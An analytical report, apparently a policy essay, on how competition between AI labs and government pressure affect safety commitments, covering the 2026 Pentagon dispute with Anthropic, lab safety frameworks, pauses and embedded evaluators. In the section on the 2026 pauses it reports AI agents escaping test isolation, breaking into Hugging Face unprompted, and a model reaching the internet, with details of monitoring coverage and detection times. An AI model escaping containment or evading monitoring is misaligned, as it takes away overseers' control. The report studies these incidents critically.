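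Throughout, Anthropic's contractual terms had barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or directly see what the military did with its models. In June 2025 Claude received clearance for use with the most sensitive categories of unclassified government data, and the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

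In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Anthropic also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

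On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, turned the demand into general policy. According to Tillipman, Hegseth's AI strategy memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told them to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend.

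Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

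Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March.

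The designation threatened Anthropic's wider business as well as replacing it as a supplier. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

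If blacklisting costs the lab a further amount P, refusing is worthwhile only when V > q(R + P)/(1 − q). With a $200 million contract, an even chance that a rival accepts, and a $2 billion penalty, the lab would have to value the safeguard at more than $2.2 billion, compared with $200 million if it risked losing only the contract. Anthropic still refused, perhaps because it cared very strongly about the two restrictions, expected the courts to protect it, or doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat.

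### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the designation. Earlier that day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had also told the Pentagon it should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. So OpenAI took the business that Anthropic's refusal had opened up, but it does not appear to have encouraged the punishment.

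OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. It also announced red lines much like Anthropic's and said it would enforce them through technical controls. The models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could run and update classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) and cleared staff could monitor them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that the company claimed its deal had more safeguards than any other for classified AI work, including Anthropic's.

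Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The ban covers tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sources, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

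The table compares the terms Anthropic wanted with what OpenAI has disclosed, drawing mainly on Tillipman's analysis.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | Explicit ban on mass surveillance | Ban on intentional surveillance, tied to existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | Explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons | Limits tied to existing law and Pentagon policy |
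| Who first interprets the limits | Reportedly Anthropic | The Pentagon |
| Technical control after delivery | None | OpenAI says it can screen and monitor use |

Tillipman thinks the wording leaves the Pentagon a lot of room to interpret it. If information about Americans turned up during a broader task, an agency could argue that it had not intended to monitor them. OpenAI could dispute the government's reading of the law, but probably only months or years after the use. She also asks what happens if OpenAI's technical controls block a lawful use that the contract appears to permit.

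Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI's position depended on its rivals. He told employees he hoped the government would tolerate the company's safety controls, even if they were annoying, because its models were the best. He then said that at least one other supplier, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the government wanted. As a competitor's prediction, this is weak evidence about xAI, but it is better evidence that Altman saw a more permissive rival as a limit on what he could ask for.

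### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements to put their models on classified networks. Much less is known about the terms of their contracts than about OpenAI's, and neither company answered The Intercept's questions about its contracts. OpenAI's February contract has a section on overseeing the system, which the government redacted in full. The released records for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that may mean very little because the government had not yet released their classified-network contracts.

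The Pentagon added more suppliers on 1 May, when it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for "lawful operational use" (The Washington Times, 2026). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* (2026) counts eight companies and presumes that the others accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. Not all of them develop frontier models, so they are not interchangeable replacements for Claude, but the Pentagon would still have found it easier to do without any one lab in May than in February.

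The US government still seemed to want to work with Anthropic in February and March. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations emailed Amodei draft contract language and said the two sides were "very close". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A lab is harder to replace when it has something its rivals lack, and this may have protected Anthropic's position more than its contract did.

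### What the contract records add

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract, called P00003, describes "Mission Models" designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". It also reports that a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that the company agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

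OpenAI says the released P00003 was an earlier draft, that the company rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company. However, a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not final. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. The final contract of 27 February has a section on testing, evaluating and refining these models, but the government has blacked out its text.

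On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. If OpenAI's version is right, the company turned down the request and still got the contract, which counts against the idea that a replaceable supplier has to accept whatever the buyer proposes. Some reduction in refusals may be harmless, because military and public-health staff have legitimate questions that a company would not want to answer for the general public. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

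The February contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. The engineers might notice misuse that a distant supplier would miss, but their presence would also make OpenAI more dependent on its relationship with the military. Because the contract is redacted, readers can't tell whether the engineers have any power to stop a use they object to.

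### The court rulings

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition because it had stated its restrictions openly and had no access to its models once the Pentagon deployed them.

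She also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court cited the difficulty of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

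The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

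The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still buy it, and contractors may use it for unrelated business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

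Neither court gave a lab the right to keep both a safeguard and a contract. Even Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Her ruling limits the penalty P but leaves the replacement-supplier problem unchanged.

### Did rivals undercut Anthropic?

The timing supports the view that competition for government contracts weakens safeguards. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had not raised such concerns, and within three days OpenAI had accepted the general rule that Anthropic had rejected. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but Tillipman, who was not a competitor, reaches a related conclusion about who gets to interpret the limits.

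OpenAI can argue that it obtained similar protections in another way, and parts of that argument are persuasive. Amodei objected, among other things, that current law lets agencies use commercial data for mass surveillance, and the March amendment addresses such data directly. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. OpenAI could stop a prohibited use as it happens if its monitoring works as the company says.

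OpenAI has not published the full contract, so the public cannot check whether its controls would hold if the Pentagon disagreed with it. The disclosed terms suggest that OpenAI gave up some authority to interpret the limits in exchange for some technical control over the system. Whether this is a weaker safeguard depends mostly on whether the Pentagon lets OpenAI use that control.

Competition was also only part of the cause. If rivals had been perfect substitutes, Hegseth could have cancelled the contract and bought from them without threats or a blacklist. Competition reduced the harm Anthropic's refusal did to the Pentagon, and government pressure then made refusing far more damaging for Anthropic. OpenAI's deal improved after protests from users and employees, so competition for customers and staff was favoring stronger safeguards.

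### Should a supplier decide at all?

Many of the Pentagon's defenders deny that anyone weakened a legitimate safeguard. They argue that an elected government answers to voters and the courts for how it uses force, and that a company should not be able to overrule it through terms of service. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a supplier of critical military AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work.

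This is a serious argument, and some critics of the Pentagon share part of it. Khlaaf also worries about private companies deciding questions of warfare that should be left to a state. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The argument seems stronger for surveillance than for autonomous weapons. How far a government may monitor its citizens is a political question, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority to answer it. Tillipman would leave it to Congress and the courts, which she thinks are better placed to decide than either party to a procurement contract. But the claim that Claude is too unreliable to select targets without human supervision is partly a technical judgement, and Anthropic is likely to know Claude's weaknesses best. A government can overrule such a warning, but it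 would be unwise to choose suppliers in a way that discourages them from giving one.

### From permitted uses to testing

The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude. No one has shown that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI shortened a safety test or neglected alignment research to win a military contract. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence about such corner-cutting or the labs' own safety frameworks.

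A usage restriction is in some ways a poor stand-in for a safety test. Everyone could read Anthropic's two conditions, so its refusal became public, and employees and customers could take sides. A lab that quietly cut its testing would probably face no such protest, and nothing would push it to make amends. But the Pentagon wanted the usage restrictions gone, whereas it presumably wants models that work reliably, and it runs some tests itself.

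Several of the government's positions apply to the models' built-in safeguards. Tillipman reads Hegseth's memo as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. The appeals court also counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as support for calling the company a risk. A lab that wants federal business could make its models refuse less often for all customers, since training and maintaining a separate government version costs money. The models might then comply with dangerous requests from customers outside the government.

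## Do labs lower their own safety rules when a rival moves ahead?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for testing, securing and delaying dangerous models, and both sets of rules allow the company to relax a precaution because a rival is less careful. Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise in February 2026 and named competition as the reason. Later that year both companies slowed some of their work, although OpenAI did so mainly after its models had escaped from their test environments.

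### Anthropic's promises about competitors

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far.

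Anthropic's own plans can fall well short of its advice to the industry. For a model that could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security near the fourth of the five levels on a scale from RAND, a research institute. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation if other developers do not.

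An appendix adds promises for three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then at least match their overall level of protection, and will delay if it has to.
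- A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

This list may omit the most likely situation, in which two or three labs are close together and none is sure how careful the others are. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case. Its commitment to match careful competitors also depends on all of them being careful, so a single careless lab in China could release Anthropic from it, even if every lab in allied countries were careful.

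The promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has revised what that means. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model qualifies only if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is making progress twice as fast. A model that is dangerous in some other way, such as by helping people make weapons, would not qualify on that basis.

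Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In the July version, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations the appendix does not cover. This is still much weaker than a promise to pause.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable, and the company publishes their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Stricter rules apply if the company relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must then approve the report, and Anthropic must describe how its rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It can redact parts of the public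 version.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. It rates dangerous abilities as High if they make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and as Critical if they could open up new ones. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out that line at the time.

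Under the clause, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. It can then lower the safeguards it requires for the ability in question, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI publicly acknowledges it. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must release enough information to support that claim. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

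A rival's behaviour can also affect the decision on an ordinary release, though less conspicuously, because the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models as one factor when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival has already released something dangerous, OpenAI's existing safeguards might look sufficient when they otherwise would not. The public acknowledgement requirement is in the clause on rivals, so it might not apply here.

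OpenAI has promised to revise the framework but does not appear to have removed the clause. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, apparently still using the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

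| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What loosens the rule | Anthropic loses its lead, or lacks strong evidence that all close competitors are careful | OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| What changes | The promise to delay no longer applies | Required safeguards can fall, but must stay above the rival's |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk is important | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
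| What the public learns | How rivals compare and how this affected the decision | That OpenAI has made the change, and why it is still more protective |

The two policies have opposite effects when a lab cannot tell how careful a rival is. Under OpenAI's policy, safeguards should stay where they are, while under Anthropic's, the company has no commitment to delay. This difference could matter a great deal in practice because labs know little about each other's safety work.

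### How two conditional rules can pull each other down

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are both about to finish models that could greatly speed up AI research, and neither has a clear lead. Anthropic would like to spend four months on testing. But it doesn't know whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, so it hasn't promised to wait. Its board and trust approve a release after two months.

OpenAI studies the release and concludes that the safeguards are not comparable to its own. It announces this and cuts its testing from four months to ten weeks. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic cites OpenAI's lower standard as a reason to think its own model adds little to the overall danger. Both labs now do less testing, though both have published their reasons and neither has broken a rule.

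OpenAI's promise to keep its safety standards above its rival's should stop the decline. If both labs made that promise and judged each other accurately, the more careful lab could lower its standards only to just above the other's. The less careful lab would have no less careful rival to cite as a reason for lowering its own.

Labs cannot judge each other accurately because most safety work happens out of sight. If each lab sees only 80% of the other's safeguards and sets its own 10% above what it sees, its new level will be 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times its rival's. If both start at 10 and take turns adjusting, their successive levels are 8.8, 7.7, 6.8, 6.0, 5.3 and 4.6. After three adjustments each, they have about half their original safeguards, and each believes it is the more careful of the two. With a 10% margin, each lab would need to see at least 91% of the other's safeguards to avoid this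 decline.

No lab appears to have lowered its safety rules yet because a rival moved ahead. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses while careless ones move ahead, had not arisen. In its statements since August, OpenAI describes stricter safeguards and does not invoke the clause on rivals.

Conditional rules might even help keep standards up. In Han and colleagues' model of a long race, a team that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move can drive out unsafe play. A lab has less reason to start cutting corners if it knows that doing so will free its rivals to do the same. But this again requires each lab to see what the other is doing, since a mistaken accusation can set off a decline in standards.

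### Does restraint hand the lead to someone worse?

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that if one lab paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that responsible labs would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

The argument for skipping safeguards to stay ahead can be right, but it depends on how much worse the rival is and how likely a pause is to put it ahead. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab leads with full safeguards, 20% if it leads after skipping some of them, and 30% if a careless rival leads. If pausing to complete the safeguards has a probability x of giving the rival the lead, the risk after a pause is (10 + 20x)%, which is below 20% as long as x is below one half. If the risk under the rival's lead is 60% instead, the careful lab should pause only if x is below one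 fifth.

These numbers are invented, and a lab is poorly placed to estimate the real ones because it has a financial interest in concluding that its rivals are reckless and that any delay would be fatal. If two labs each believe the other is reckless, both will skip the safeguards and think they are acting responsibly.

A pause could well change which lab leads if it lasts a year, but probably not if it lasts two weeks. Anthropic's old policy set no limit on how long the company might have to wait, which makes its worry easier to understand. But this is a better argument for limiting the length of a unilateral pause than for dropping the promise to pause in most situations.

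The change also weakened Anthropic's influence. The company says it hopes to get other labs to follow its recommendations partly by setting an example. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. He asks why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic cannot. Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to be a living document, and it did announce and explain the change.

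Anthropic weakened a safety commitment to avoid falling behind, which fits the description of corner-cutting, but it argued that its position at the front makes the world safer. Whether the label applies depends on how one sees that motive. The policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline in the Pentagon dispute, though that dispute was about different commitments. The decision is good evidence that competition can weaken a written rule, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic tests its models less, because the company has kept its existing protections and added the Risk Reports.

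### The pauses of 2026

Labs' actions in the second half of 2026 suggest that they can slow down despite competition. The table lists the main steps the companies took and the reasons they gave.

| Step | Stated reason | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks in the summer | An escape by its models and Astra's hacking ability | Completed |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models in September | A second escape | Lasted 11 days |
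| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | Held back as of 18 November |
| Anthropic delays the first stage of training new models by six weeks | A decision made independently of any incident | Little detail published |
| Anthropic offers outside evaluators employee-like access | Public accountability | Began in October |
| OpenAI pledges to match Anthropic's offer | Public accountability and the White House accord | Began in November, with narrower access |

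OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were taking an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

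OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to this incident and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems.

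According to the same post, before July OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. The new system covers much more and takes up roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI does not explain why its earlier coverage was incomplete, but a lab in a close race has an obvious reason to avoid spending that much computing power on monitoring.

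The gap in monitoring appears to have mattered. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring in place, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what had gone wrong, so the result probably overstates somewhat how well the system works.

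On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

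This restraint was real and expensive, but OpenAI showed it only after its models had twice escaped, so it is little evidence of whether the company would have slowed down because of a warning alone. OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability is a partial exception. The company tightened its controls before it was sure that the model had reached the Critical level, and when nobody had reported any harm from Astra.

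Anthropic's six-week delay might be better evidence that a lab will hold back without an accident prompting it. The company told TechCrunch that it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But without a fuller account of the reasons, outsiders cannot rule out an ordinary change of schedule.

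Other evidence from the same months reflects less well on OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the case could bring out internal documents showing whether competition led OpenAI to take the risks it did.

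### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September Amodei proposed that labs bring outside evaluators into their offices and give them much the same access as employees. Anthropic said it would do so, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it they promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

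Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started work. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

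METR may also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the decision, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains. METR has more access than any other evaluator, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations, each with a particular task:

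- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it describes in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
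- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can see some very sensitive material, including source code, training data and unfinished models. But OpenAI controls much more of the process than Anthropic does. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

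OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), who is more sympathetic, reaches much the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting the accord, without mentioning the stronger pledge.

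The accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. "Independent assessment" can mean six people with laptops and free access to the building, or a six-week review on terms the company negotiated. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to act on the accord, but it is less clear what the other four signatories have done.

### Is there a race to the top?

A race to the top is competition in which being safer than rivals wins customers, staff or political support. The evaluator pledges are the best example from 2026. Anthropic made an offer, and OpenAI, its main rival, felt it had to match it. Anthropic then delivered a version that outsiders could use to criticise OpenAI, whose own programme would probably have looked generous without that comparison.

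However, Altman made his pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and OpenAI has linked its programme to a promise made to the White House. Competition seems to have spread a particular safety practice after accidents and political pressure had already created demand for one.

Competition also appears to encourage easy safety measures more than burdensome ones. A lab that hosts six outsiders gives up some secrecy and suffers some embarrassment, but hardly slows down. By contrast, neither company appears to have presented its pauses as a response to the other's. Anthropic's policy has the same bias, since the company promises to try to copy a rival's better precaution only when this would be no more burdensome for it than it was for the rival.

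Nearly all of this evidence comes from the labs, which chose which pauses to announce, how to explain them and which downsides to mention. Outside investigators studied the Hugging Face attack, but they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR's reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI should be more informative, particularly because METR will have worked at both.

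OpenAI now argues that it should not have to rely on voluntary restraint. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other labs were applying comparable standards, InfoCom reports. Amodei had made his own proposals for legislation a few hours before Altman and Brockman made theirs.

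A common standard would need a measure that every lab trusts. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. It has published its own models' scores over time, although People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that they are competitively sensitive. Outsiders cannot check the scores because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that they are hard to compare between labs and miss some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, and antitrust law may restrict agreements between labs.

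## Why would a member government loosen safety rules for its own labs?

A national law could stop a country's labs from lowering their safety standards to compete with each other, since every lab would have to obey it. But governments are also competing, and one that makes its labs test more may regret it. Much of the benefit goes to its allies, who would also be harmed by the accidents that testing prevents, and an ally's labs may win work while its own are busy testing.

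Governments appear to have acted on these incentives at least once, when France and Germany tried to exempt their AI companies from binding EU rules in 2023. In 2026 many allied governments were asking for stricter testing, although most have no leading lab that would have to undergo it.

### Why allies provide too little of a shared good

In the 1960s many observers thought that the United States was paying too much of the cost of defending NATO. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that this could happen even if every ally acted sensibly in its own interest. An army that deters an attack on one member deters attacks on the others at little extra cost, and the alliance cannot easily deny this protection to a member that has not paid. Each government therefore buys defence until another unit costs more than it is worth to that government alone. Because no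 government counts the value to the other members, the alliance ends up with less defence than its members would choose together.

The largest members also pay more than their share. Suppose a large country would buy 10 units of defence on its own, and a small one would buy 4. Once they are allies, the large country still buys 10. The small one already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it may buy none. The imbalance is less extreme if the small country puts some of the money it saves back into defence.

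Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against NATO's defence budgets for 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Italy 4.1%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between a country's size and its defence burden was 0.49, a moderate relationship with some large exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 countries and the second-heaviest burden, probably because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

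Olson and Zeckhauser add that in an all-out war, a country may keep up its own effort no matter how much its allies contribute, as Britain did from 1941 to 1944. The burden then no longer shifts to the largest members, but the alliance's total effort is still less than the best amount.

When an AI accident could cross borders, one country's safety testing also protects its neighbors. For example, tests that kept a French lab's model from escaping and damaging power networks across Europe would protect Germans and Italians too, but France would still have to pay for the tests and bear the delay.

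### A worked example

Suppose a bloc has five equal members, and one is considering stricter tests for its labs. The tests would prevent an expected loss of 20 across the bloc. The member would lose 6 by adopting them, with 2 spent on testing and 4 in project share that passes to an ally during the delay.

The member declines because it would receive only a fifth of the benefit, or 4, and lose 6. The bloc as a whole would gain the full 20 and lose only 2, because an ally would pick up 4 of what the member gives up, so the bloc would be better off by 18. That ally would gain 8 and the other three members 4 each, while the careful government would lose 2.

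Suppose safety tests cost a member government 6 and prevent a loss of 20 across the bloc. A member that would bear half the loss gains 10 from the tests, so it would pay for them even if no other member contributed. A member that would bear less than 30% of the loss would spend more on the tests than it gained. If the members share the loss equally, each would find the tests worthwhile in a bloc of three, but none would in a bloc of four.

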